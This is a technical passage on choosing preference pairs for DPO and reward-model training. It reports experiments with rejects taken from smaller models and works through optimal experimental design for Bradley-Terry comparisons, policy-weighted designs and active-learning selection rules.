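*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* changes only the rejected responses. Its students are Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each student was first trained with supervised learning on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then with DPO on another 24,248 problems. Each chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed all the tests, and each rejected response failed at least one. The rejected responses came from the student before supervised training, the student after it, or a smaller model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 5,000 new problems, with four sampled answers per problem.

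| Student | Supervised training only | Original student's rejects | Trained student's rejects | Smaller Qwen models' rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

Rejected responses from smaller models gave better results than the student's own in all 18 settings. For the three smaller students, DPO with their own mistakes was even worse than further supervised training on the same chosen responses. Generating rejects with the smaller models also took only an estimated 0.9 to 50.1 per cent of the computation that the original student needed to generate its own.

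The advantage of using smaller models' rejects is smaller when the model picks the most likely option at each step instead of sampling. The 72B student's accuracy was then 68.3 per cent with the original student's rejects and between 68.1 and 68.6 per cent with those of smaller models. Switching to sampling lowered the 7B student's accuracy from 58.6 to 52.7 per cent with the trained student's rejects, but only from 60.5 to 58.5 per cent with the 0.5B model's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more reliable sampling. DPO against the student's own text may make sampling less reliable by lowering the probability of wording that the student also uses in correct answers.

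In mathematics, the pattern was similar but weaker for the largest student. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 14B student scored 81.3 per cent with the original student's rejects and 83.2 per cent with the 3B model's. The 72B student scored 91.8 per cent with its own rejects, 92.7 per cent with the 32B model's, and 91.5 to 91.7 per cent with those of the other three smaller Qwen models.

To vary the source gradually, the study mixed rejects from the original 14B student and Llama 3.2 1B. As Llama's share rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, the programming score rose from 59.73 to 61.58, 62.04, 62.67 and 63.28. Replacing the first quarter of the rejects produced about half the total gain. Scores followed the same pattern when the replacements came from Qwen2.5 3B, rising from 59.58 to 62.63.

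Three controls test what the rejected responses need to contain. The first replaces them with gibberish of the same length. The second replaces them with a smaller model's rejected responses to other prompts, renaming the function to match the new prompt and checking that the code still fails. The third does the same but also shuffles the code's tokens, which destroys its meaning and syntax.

| Student | Supervised training only | Gibberish | Shuffled | Reassigned | Original pairing |
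|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Gibberish helped only the 7B student by more than a negligible amount. Reassigned code recovered between half and all of the gain over gibberish, which means that much of the benefit doesn't come from seeing a wrong answer to the same problem. Even shuffled code helped by 0.5 to 0.7 points. These differences are small, but they go in the same direction for all four students. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the prompt, especially for the 72B student.

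The study's main explanation is that good rejects have a low probability under the reference policy. To test this for the 14B student, the researchers sampled eight rejects per prompt from each source and selected an unlikely, a random or a likely one. They kept only prompts for which all three passed the same share of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens.

| Source of rejects | Unlikely | Random | Likely |
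|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| 14B (original student) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Unlikely rejects beat likely ones for every source, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The difference between sources is larger. The student's unlikely rejects and the 3B model's random ones had the same average log probability per token (−0.363), but the scores were 59.9 and 62.9, so something other than probability makes the student's own mistakes poor rejects.

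Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the difference either. The chosen responses lost probability with every source of rejected responses. Their log probability fell by almost the same amount with rejected responses from the 0.5B model (6.7) as with those from the trained student (6.8), but the 0.5B model's responses led to one of the best scores and the student's led to the worst. Fixed roles can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in every pair.

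### Close pairs or distant ones

These findings seem to conflict with the advice to keep pairs minimally different. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, every rejected response is wrong, so the reward gap is constant if we count only correctness. DCRM would then select the reject closest to the chosen response, which is often a near miss. In the study, however, less likely rejects and those from weaker models work better.

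An example from the study shows what each kind of pair can teach. The task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number but never anything below zero, so it fails only if all the numbers are negative. Describe each program by two features, whether it selects the maximum (1) or the minimum (−1), and whether it has the false limit at zero (1 or 0). The correct program is $(1,0)$ and the two wrong ones are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Subtracting them from the correct program gives

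$$(1,0)-(-1,0)=(2,0), \qquad (1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1)$$

Training on the distant pair teaches the policy to select the maximum, whereas training on the close pair only removes the false limit. A close pair is therefore efficient if its one difference is what the policy needs to learn, but of little use if the policy rarely makes the mistake that the pair corrects.

The two sides also measure closeness differently. Edit distance compares the two texts, CHES compares the model's internal vectors, and reference likelihood concerns only the rejected response. A rejected response can share most of its words with the chosen one and still be unlikely under the reference model. The tasks differ too. Two chat responses can differ in tone, length and format without either being worse, so the policy can learn more irrelevant differences from them than from two programs, which either pass their tests or fail.

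To decide between them, one could start from the eight-candidate pools and independently vary the rejects' edit distance from the chosen response and their likelihood under the reference model. This would give four datasets (close and likely, close and unlikely, distant and likely, distant and unlikely), with the chosen response and the share of tests passed held fixed. Most of the effects so far are about a point, so each dataset would need several training runs. If close rejects gave better results at equal likelihood, the advice to minimise differences would hold for code as well. If distant rejects gave better results, the advice might still hold for chat. Repeating the experiment on chat responses with equal reward gaps and lengths would test that.

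## Choosing pairs by the information their labels carry

The pairing rules so far mostly assume that a reward model has already scored the pool. If people supply the labels, the developer has to choose pairs before knowing the reward gaps, and can afford to label only a small share of them. A pool of 200 responses contains 19,900 pairs. Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design. Before collecting data, they calculate how precise the estimates would be under each possible set of measurements, and then pick the set that gives the most precise estimates.

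### The information in one label

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describes the response, often taken from inside a language model, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. For a pair of responses, let $z=\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)$ be the difference in features and $p=\sigma(\theta^\top z)$ the chance that $y_1$ wins. If $a$ is 1 when $y_1$ wins and 0 when it loses, the log probability of the label changes with $\theta$ at the rate

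$$\nabla_\theta\log P(a)=(a-p)\,z$$

A label therefore moves the estimate along $z$, and a surprising result moves it further than an expected one. The average of this vector times its own transpose is the Fisher information of the comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-p)^2\big]\,zz^\top = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.018 for a reward gap of 4, where the result is almost a foregone conclusion. The outer product $zz^\top$ is a matrix that records which features differ and by how much. Averaging over a design $D$, which gives each pair $e$ a share $D(e)$ of the labels, produces the information matrix

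$$M_D=\sum_e D(e)\,p_e(1-p_e)\,z_ez_e^\top, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}M_D^{-1}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from $n$ labels and the approximation holds when $n$ is large. For a single pair with $z=1$, this formula gives the earlier standard error of 0.23 for 100 labels at a win chance of 73 per cent.

Ranking designs requires reducing this matrix to a single number. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant, $\det M_D$, which minimises the volume of the region in which $\theta$ probably lies. A trace design, also called A-optimal, minimises $\mathrm{tr}(M_D^{-1})$, the sum of the variances of the individual weights. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the trace to get short confidence intervals for each quantity separately, and describes the determinant as a measure of joint uncertainty. If some errors matter more than others,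 the designer can minimise a weighted trace, $\mathrm{tr}(WM_D^{-1})$, where the matrix $W$ sets how much an error in each direction counts.

### The shape of the comparison graph

In the simplest case, each response has its own unknown reward and no features link them. The vector $z$ then has a 1 for one response, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The average of $zz^\top$ over the design is the Laplacian $L$ of the comparison graph, whose edges are the compared pairs. Adding a constant to every reward does not change any win probability, so $L$ has no ordinary inverse. The pseudoinverse $L^\dagger$ replaces it, inverting $L$ only along directions that can be estimated from comparisons.

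With four responses of equal reward, both responses in any pair are equally likely to be preferred, so $M_D=L/4$. With 120 labels, the total variance of the estimated rewards, measured from their average, is $4\,\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)/120$. The last column of the table gives the total variance for rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6.

| Design | $\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)$ | Total variance, equal rewards | Total variance, rewards 2 apart |
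|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, 20 labels each | 4.5 | 0.150 | 0.865 |
| One response against the other three, 40 labels each | 6.75 | 0.225 | 1.419 |
| A chain of neighbours, 40 labels each | 7.5 | 0.250 | 0.595 |

(In the second row, the response with a reward of 2 meets the others.)

When the rewards are equal, comparing all pairs works best. Each pair gets only 20 labels of its own, but indirect comparisons through the other two responses double the information, so every estimated difference has a variance of 0.1. In the chain, the difference between neighbours also has a variance of 0.1, from 40 direct labels. But the two ends are three steps apart, and the variances of those steps add up to 0.3.

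The order changes when the rewards are spaced out. The response with a reward of 6 beats the one with a reward of 0 in 99.8 per cent of comparisons, so 20 labels on that pair add almost no information. The chain uses all its labels on neighbours, where the outcome is least certain.

The determinant ranks the designs somewhat differently. With one reward fixed at zero, the determinant of the Laplacian is 0.074 for the design that compares all pairs and 0.037 for both the chain and the star (one response against the rest). *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that if a D-optimal design uses the fewest possible pairs (three for four responses), those pairs form a chain. A star of four responses is therefore not D-optimal for any rewards.

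This dependence on the rewards is the main difficulty for a designer, who collects labels in order to learn the rewards. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, study it with small examples that they can solve completely. In the preprint of that paper, they conclude that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the rewards, and they suggest maximin efficient designs, which maximize the worst-case efficiency over all possible rewards. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) gives exact formulas for D-optimal designs on some graphs. Its simulations suggest that whenever such a design contains a ring of four or more responses, it also compares two responses that are not neighbors in the ring.

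In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) study how the shape of the graph affects the error when the number of responses $m$ is large. If judges gave a noisy number for each difference in reward, the worst-case squared error would be within constant factors of $\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)/n$. For choices between two responses, they conjecture the same rule and prove looser bounds, which still show that the error grows as $m^2/n$ for all pairs and for the star, and at least as fast as $m^3/n$ for a chain. With 16 responses of equal reward, $\mathrm{tr}(L^\dagger)$ is 112.5 for all pairs, 211 for the star and 637.5 for the chain.

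A design also does badly if a single pair connects two thoroughly compared groups of responses, since every comparison between the groups then depends on that pair. But a good design doesn't need many distinct pairs. An expander, a sparse graph with no such bottleneck, gives an error of the same order as the complete graph. With 200 responses, comparing each with six others chosen at random usually produces an expander and takes 600 pairs instead of 19,900.

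All these results assume that the rewards are bounded. Without a bound, the worst-case error is infinite, because we can't tell from the labels whether a response that always wins has a reward 8 higher than the others or 80 higher.

### The most informative reward gap

When rewards depend on features, close pairs may not be the most informative, unlike in the four-response example. Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times a single feature, such as the number of correct facts in an answer. A pair that differs by $z$ facts carries $z^2p(1-p)$ units of information about the slope $\theta$. If the true slope is 1, $z$ is also the reward gap.

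| Reward gap | Better response wins, per cent | Information about the gap itself | Information about the slope | About the slope, with 10 per cent random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 0.269 |
| 2.4 | 92 | 0.076 | 0.439 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.004 |

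A label carries the most information about the slope at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 per cent of the time. An error in the slope has a larger effect on the predicted gap when the responses are further apart. An error of 0.1 changes the predicted gap by 0.24 if the responses differ by 2.4 facts, but by only 0.05 if they differ by half a fact. Beyond 2.4, the outcome becomes so predictable that a wider gap no longer helps. When each response has its own unknown reward, a wide gap loses this advantage, because a label can reveal only the gap between those two responses. The information is then $p(1-p)$, which is highest at a gap of zero.

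Careless answers make distant pairs less informative. If 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the win chance becomes $\tilde p=0.05+0.9p$, and the information about the gap $d$ becomes $(d\tilde p/dd)^2/\big(\tilde p(1-\tilde p)\big)$. The best gap for learning the slope falls to about 2. At a gap of 4, three-quarters of the information is lost, because a rare win by the worse response could be a careless answer.

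Two papers give different but compatible advice on how close the responses in a pair should be, because one concerns closeness in reward and the other closeness in features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs with small reward differences because they are the most ambiguous. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, warn against comparing two excellent responses that are close together in feature space, because the result reveals little. They would rather compare one of them with a response further away.

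Suppose accuracy and brevity each add 1 to the reward per unit. A response that is 3 units more accurate than another but 3 units less brief ties with it. Because their features differ so much, the label carries 4.5 units of information about how people trade accuracy for brevity. Two nearly identical responses would also tie, but their label would carry almost no information because $z$ would be close to zero.

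However, no number of exact ties can reveal the overall scale of the rewards. The designer also needs pairs in which one response is better in both respects, and the most informative of these, with a lead of 1.2 units in each, carries only 0.22 units of information. The scale is unnecessary for ranking responses but matters for training a policy, because the optimal policy depends on $e^{r/\beta}$, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who trains a policy therefore needs mostly near-ties between very different responses, along with some pairs that have a clear winner. Finding near-ties requires a rough idea of the rewards, which is one reason to choose pairs in several batches.

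### Why fixed labels are different

This analysis doesn't apply directly to labels from a reward model. The higher-scoring item always wins, so $p$ is 0 or 1 and $p(1-p)$ is zero for every pair. The labels can still be informative, because the formula only describes what a learner gains from outcomes that vary.

A fixed label reveals only the sign of $\theta^\top z$. The quickest way to learn from signs is a binary search, which Scheid and colleagues mention as an alternative to their method. With two features, for example, the direction of $\theta$ initially lies within a known half-circle, and each well-chosen pair halves the range, so ten labels narrow it from 180 degrees to less than 0.2 degrees. But the scale of the rewards stays unknown however many labels one collects.

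A developer with a reward model already has the scores and doesn't need to infer them from labels. The pairs then matter for how they affect DPO training. The results of the seven-point reward grid therefore don't test the theory of informative labels. The theory would apply if the developer drew each label at random, using the win probability that the scores imply.

### Designs for accurate rewards

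Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply D-optimal design to questions with several answers each. Their method, called Dope, chooses which questions to send to annotators, who then rank all the answers. Let $A_i$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences between all pairs of answers to question $i$. Dope finds the distribution $\pi$ over questions that maximises

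$$\log\det V_\pi, \qquad V_\pi=\sum_i\pi(i)\,A_iA_i^\top$$

The aim is to predict reward differences accurately on every question, including those no annotator sees. The distribution that maximises the determinant serves this aim because it also minimises the largest value of $\mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}A_i)$, which measures the uncertainty about question $i$. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this for single vectors, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend it to lists. With $k$ features, this minimum equals $k$, and some optimal design uses at most $k(k+1)/2$ questions.

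Choosing pairs this way can save many labels. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 pairs differ only in one feature and the last pair differs only in another. A developer who picks pairs at random will use about one label in 1,000 on the second feature, while a D-optimal design assigns half the labels to it.

In one experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions, with five answers each, from Nectar, a dataset of answers by several language models. Dope ordered the answers as well after 150 rankings as the next-best method did after 500. On 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, it needed 300 labels to match what the next-best methods, including random selection, achieved with 1,000. But the team simulated these labels using a reward model, which they had fitted to the real labels using the same features as Dope. The rewards were therefore exactly linear in the features, and the simulated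 annotators followed the assumed choice model perfectly. The reduction in labels may be smaller with real annotators.

Scheid and colleagues choose individual pairs from the pool instead of whole lists. Their method, ODPO, uses the design that minimises the largest value of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ over all possible pairs, where $V$ is the average of $zz^\top$ under the design. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, this design is again D-optimal, and the two methods coincide if each question has only two answers. ODPO is designed to keep the simple regret small, which is the largest amount of true reward lost on any prompt when the developer picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

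They prove that the regret under ODPO shrinks in proportion to $k/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case. But the constant is about 30 in the upper bound and 0.002 in the lower one. With 100 features, the upper bound drops below 2, the largest loss possible under their assumptions, only after about 33 million labels. So the theorem supports the choice of design, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. The paper's main text has no experiments.

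Both methods leave $p(1-p)$ out of the design because it depends on the unknown weights. Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with a lower bound. In both analyses, the features and the weights have length at most 1, so the reward gap is at most 2 and $p(1-p)$ lies between 0.105 and 0.25. Leaving it out can therefore distort the value of a pair by a factor of at most 2.4. The omission matters more in real pools, which often contain pairs in which the better response wins more than 88 per cent of the time.

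### A design for the final policy

A reward model is a means to a good policy, so a developer can accept errors about responses that the policy would never produce. Han and colleagues build their design on this idea, asking which distribution $D$ over pairs gives the highest expected value of the regularised objective $J$ after DPO training on $n$ labels.

The shortfall of a policy is exactly $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Near the optimum, the divergence is approximately quadratic in the error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ of the policy's parameters:

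$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat\theta})\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top I(\theta^*)\,\Delta, \qquad I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,\psi(x,y)\big]$$

This form of $I$ applies to policies whose log probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The matrix measures how much each direction of error changes the policy. A second matrix describes the design:

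$$\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big[g_eg_e^\top\big], \qquad g_e=\beta\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big)$$

The vector $g_e$ is the rate at which the difference in implicit reward between the two responses changes with the parameters. The main theorem bounds the shortfall from both sides. For some constant $C$ and enough labels, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_n)\le\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big)$$

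and for any way of turning the same comparisons into a policy, the expected shortfall is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big)\big]$$

where both averages run over a prior distribution for the true parameters. The designer should therefore minimise $\mathrm{tr}(I\Sigma_D^\dagger)$, a weighted trace in which $I$ supplies the weights.

The meaning is clearest with one prompt and a separate parameter for each response. The criterion then becomes

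$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big)=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\sum_{i<j}\pi(y_i)\,\pi(y_j)\,R_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is proportional to the variance of the estimated reward difference between $y_i$ and $y_j$, if all win chances are equal. An error about two responses matters in proportion to the product of their probabilities. If these probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.08 for each pair with the common response and 0.01 for the pair of rare ones. The best design gives these pairs about 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the labels.

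The rare pair gets a larger share of the labels than its share of the weight. If each difference were estimated only from its own labels, the best share would be proportional to the square root of the weight, because the first few labels reduce the variance most. Labels on the rare pair also help estimate the other differences indirectly. Drawing both responses from the policy would give the rare pair only 2 per cent of the labels.

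The weighting also explains how this design can improve on a D-optimal one. Suppose that an error in one feature adds 100 times as much to the policy's expected shortfall as the same error in another, and that each pair differs in only one of the two features. A D-optimal design splits the labels equally because the determinant criterion doesn't weight errors by their effect on the shortfall. The weighted-trace design puts 91 per cent of the labels on the feature with the larger effect. The D-optimal design therefore needs 1.7 times as many labels for the same expected shortfall.

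| Design | What it makes as small as possible | Treatment of $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal design of Graßhoff and Schwabe | Joint uncertainty about the rewards | Included, for assumed rewards |
| Graphs recommended by Shah and colleagues | Worst-case squared error of the rewards | Constants that depend on the largest reward |
| Dope | Largest prediction error on any question | A lower bound |
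| ODPO | Largest loss from picking a response by its estimated reward | Constants |
| Design of Han and colleagues | Shortfall of the policy trained with DPO | Constants |

### The plug-in design and its assumptions

The matrix $I$ depends on the optimal policy, which the developer doesn't have. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy's parameters $\theta_0$ and minimise the same criterion at $\theta_0$. They prove that this plug-in design is nearly as good as the best one if $\theta_0$ is close enough to $\theta^*$. This condition is hard to meet when $\beta$ is small. With a separate parameter for each response, the optimal policy's log probabilities differ from the reference policy's by $r/\beta$ plus a constant, so with $\beta=0.1$ a reward difference of 1 between two responses changes the gap between their log probabilities by 10. The most likely responses under the optimal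 policy may then be rare under the reference policy, and the plug-in design gives them little weight.

The other assumptions are common in this kind of theory. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy class includes the optimal policy, and the parameters and features are bounded. The pool must contain responses with different features, the design must cover every direction that comparisons can reveal, and the DPO loss must have a single minimum with unlimited data. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may hold only approximately for large language models. If the policy can't represent the true rewards, the mix of pairs also changes which policy DPO converges to, as in the one-parameter example earlier. The trace criterion ignores that effect because it accounts only for label noise.

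Like the earlier designs, this one leaves out $p(1-p)$. The proofs use only its upper limit of 0.25 and a lower limit set by the largest possible reward gap, and absorb both into the constants. The two bounds therefore depend on $n$ and the design in the same way, but differ in size. In the linear case, $C$ contains the number of identifiable directions and the inverse square of the lower limit. This inverse square is about 3,200 if reward gaps can reach 4.

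As a result, the criterion does not give lopsided pairs less weight. In the example with one slope, a pair with a gap of 6 scores 6.25 times as high as one with a gap of 2.4, because the score depends only on $z^2$. With $p(1-p)$ included, the first pair carries about a fifth as much information as the second. Putting the factor back into the plug-in design wouldn't help by itself. All implicit rewards are zero at the reference policy, so every predicted win chance is one half and the factor is the same for every pair. A developer would need a rough reward model to estimate which pairs are lopsided, and could then multiply each $g_eg_e^\top$ by the estimated $p(1-p)$.

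For a language model, Han and colleagues carry out the design as follows:

1. They take the model's hidden vector at the last token of each response as its features.
2. They fit a linear function of these features to the reference policy's log probabilities and use it to estimate $I$.
3. They compute $g_e$ for every candidate pair and find the weights $w$ that minimise $\mathrm{tr}(I\,A^{-1})$, where $A=\lambda\mathbb{1}+\sum_e w_e\,g_eg_e^\top$, $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $A$ invertible.
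4. They sample pairs without replacement according to the weights.

The third step uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight to the pair with the largest value of $g_e^\top A^{-1}I\,A^{-1}g_e$. This value is high when the two responses differ in a direction that affects the policy and that the design has covered poorly so far.

### Tests of the policy-based design

The first tests use simulated problems in which the theory's assumptions hold. When each response had its own parameter, the plug-in design did almost as well as a design computed from the true parameters, and better than random pairs. Drawing pairs from the reference policy did worst and hardly improved with more labels. The team gave the responses similar rewards in this test, which keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy and favors the plug-in design.

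A second simulation had 12 features and 200 prompts with 16 responses each, which makes 24,000 possible pairs. At every budget, the policy-based design had the smallest average shortfall in $J$, 4 to 44 per cent below Dope's and 58 to 61 per cent below ActiveDPO's. The comparison with Dope is more informative because ActiveDPO normally uses the current model to choose each new batch of pairs, and here it had to choose all of them in one batch. The averages come from five generated problems, each repeated 20 times.

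Han and colleagues tested the design on a real language model by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using prompts from IMDb and only 175 comparisons. In one version, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used the design to choose 175 prompts; the baseline used the first 175. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and used the design to choose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt; the baseline used the first two responses. In both versions, the designed data gave a better trade-off between reward, measured by a sentiment classifier, and KL divergence from the reference policy. The team repeated the process 30 times for the choice of prompts and 80 times for the choice of responses, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

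It is less clear that the gains come from the policy-based criterion. The baselines choose pairs essentially arbitrarily, and a simpler rule, such as choosing the two responses with the most different features, might have done as well. The experiment is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions, which require the number of labels to grow with the number of parameters. The hidden vectors of GPT-2 Large alone have 1,280 dimensions, and 175 comparisons can provide information about at most 175 independent directions in that space.

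The largest test used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and the language model Pythia-2.8B. Han and colleagues reduced the features to 128 dimensions, selected 50 or 60 per cent of the pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the dataset's chosen responses. The model trained on the selected pairs won more often than one trained on the first pairs in the dataset, at both selection sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

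This shows that the criterion can help filter a dataset, which is a different task from choosing pairs from a large pool. People had already labelled all the pairs, and each prompt had only two responses, so the design could choose only among prompts. When half the dataset was selected, the two training sets would share about half their pairs if the design's choices were unrelated to the dataset's order. A random selection would have been a safer baseline than the first pairs, which may be unrepresentative if the dataset groups similar conversations together. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the agreement across budgets and temperatures is more convincing than any single comparison.

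## Choosing pairs in rounds as the model learns

A developer who buys labels in rounds, rather than in one batch, can use each round's labels to choose the next round's pairs. This is called active learning, and it repeats the same steps until the budget runs out:

1. Generate several responses to each of a batch of prompts.
2. Use the current model to score the possible pairs, and select some of them.
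3. Send the selected pairs to a judge.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and retrain the model.

If the developer is training a reward model, the responses can come from any fixed generator. In online DPO, the policy itself generates the responses, so the pool of responses changes as the policy learns. *CoAct* (2026) describes a variant in which the model also labels some of the pairs in each round.

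### What each rule selects

Selection rules differ in how they use the model's predictions. Suppose a reward model gives these estimates for four pairs, where the plausible range contains the reward gaps that fit the labels so far:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Win chance, per cent | Rules that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 52 | Entropy |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 98 | Largest predicted gap |
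| C | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 95 | Widest range, DeltaUCB |
| D | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 65 | InfoMax, remaining uncertainty |

The entropy rule picks A, the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50, although the model is already confident that its two responses are almost equally good. Choosing the largest predicted gap gives B, whose label is almost certain in advance. Labeling B therefore adds little information about the rewards, but the pair may still be useful for training a policy. DeltaUCB, a rule from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), picks C, the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible.

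InfoMax selects D because its win chance could be anywhere from 35 to 86 per cent, the widest spread of the four. The greedy rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also selects D. This rule measures how much the range must shrink on each side to exclude zero, which is 0.6 for D and 0.1 for A. For B and C, the order of the responses is already clear.

With neural networks, the ranges often come from an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same labels. If half the models give a response a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other half give it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and a label carries 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If all of them give 50 per cent, the entropy is the same, but a label gives no information about which models are right. BatchBALD uses this kind of disagreement to choose whole batches. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*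 (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) adapted an older method, double Thompson sampling, to reward models. The method draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the response that each scores highest.

Rules that score pairs one at a time can fill a batch with near-copies. D-optimal selection discourages this by scoring the batch as a whole. If $M$ is the information matrix so far, adding a pair with feature difference $z$ and predicted win chance $\hat p$ changes its determinant to

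$$\det(M)\,\big(1+\hat p(1-\hat p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z\big)$$

Suppose $M$ is the identity matrix and each pair adds one unit of information in its own direction. The first pair doubles the determinant. Adding a copy of that pair then multiplies the determinant by only 1.5, whereas adding a pair in an orthogonal direction doubles it again. Another way to ensure variety is to choose a coreset, a small set of pairs such that a model trained on it would closely match one trained on the whole pool. Working in rounds also provides an estimate of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, a factor that most one-batch designs leave out.

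### The rules on a plane and on language-model responses

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) illustrate the rules with points on a plane, where the true reward peaks at $(-2.5,-2.5)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$. In each of four rounds, they drew 1,000 points around the origin, used each rule to select 200 comparisons, and trained a small neural network on the results.

D-optimal selection chose widely spread points and often compared several of them with the same anchor point. The entropy rule paired points with similar rewards, which traced the contours of the reward function. The rule that chose the largest predicted reward gaps paired extreme points with many others. The coreset method, much like a determinant rule that ignores win chances, spread its comparisons widely but did not always pair points with similar rewards. BatchBALD's pairs were also varied but showed no clear pattern.

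The reward in this example is steep. Moving from the origin to $(1,1)$ raises it by about 15, so most random pairs have a nearly certain outcome. Avoiding lopsided pairs therefore matters more here than it would in a pool of similar chat responses.

The main experiment used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, considered 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs within prompts, and used existing reward models instead of human annotators to label between 125 and 1,000 of them. The team then tested how well the trained reward model ranked 500 new responses per prompt and how good its top choice was.

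Two versions of D-optimal selection, one of which also accounted for the pairs from earlier rounds, performed best and were the most stable across five repetitions. Both worked better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Comparing responses to different prompts improved efficiency in most cases and helped the entropy rule most.

Shen and colleagues evaluated reward models but didn't use them to train a policy. They also can't search every possible batch, so they calculate how much each pair contributes to the determinant of the full pool and take the pairs that contribute most. Two identical pairs receive the same score, so this shortcut can still select both.

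### What the guarantees cover

D-optimal selection reduces uncertainty about all the rewards, even where the order of two responses is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims only to get the order right. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each with its own unknown reward gap, and the gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. Determining which response in a pair is better takes roughly $1/\text{gap}^2$ labels. A rule that always selects the pair with the widest range divides its labels almost equally and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ in total. The greedy rule stops selecting a pair once its order is clear and needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

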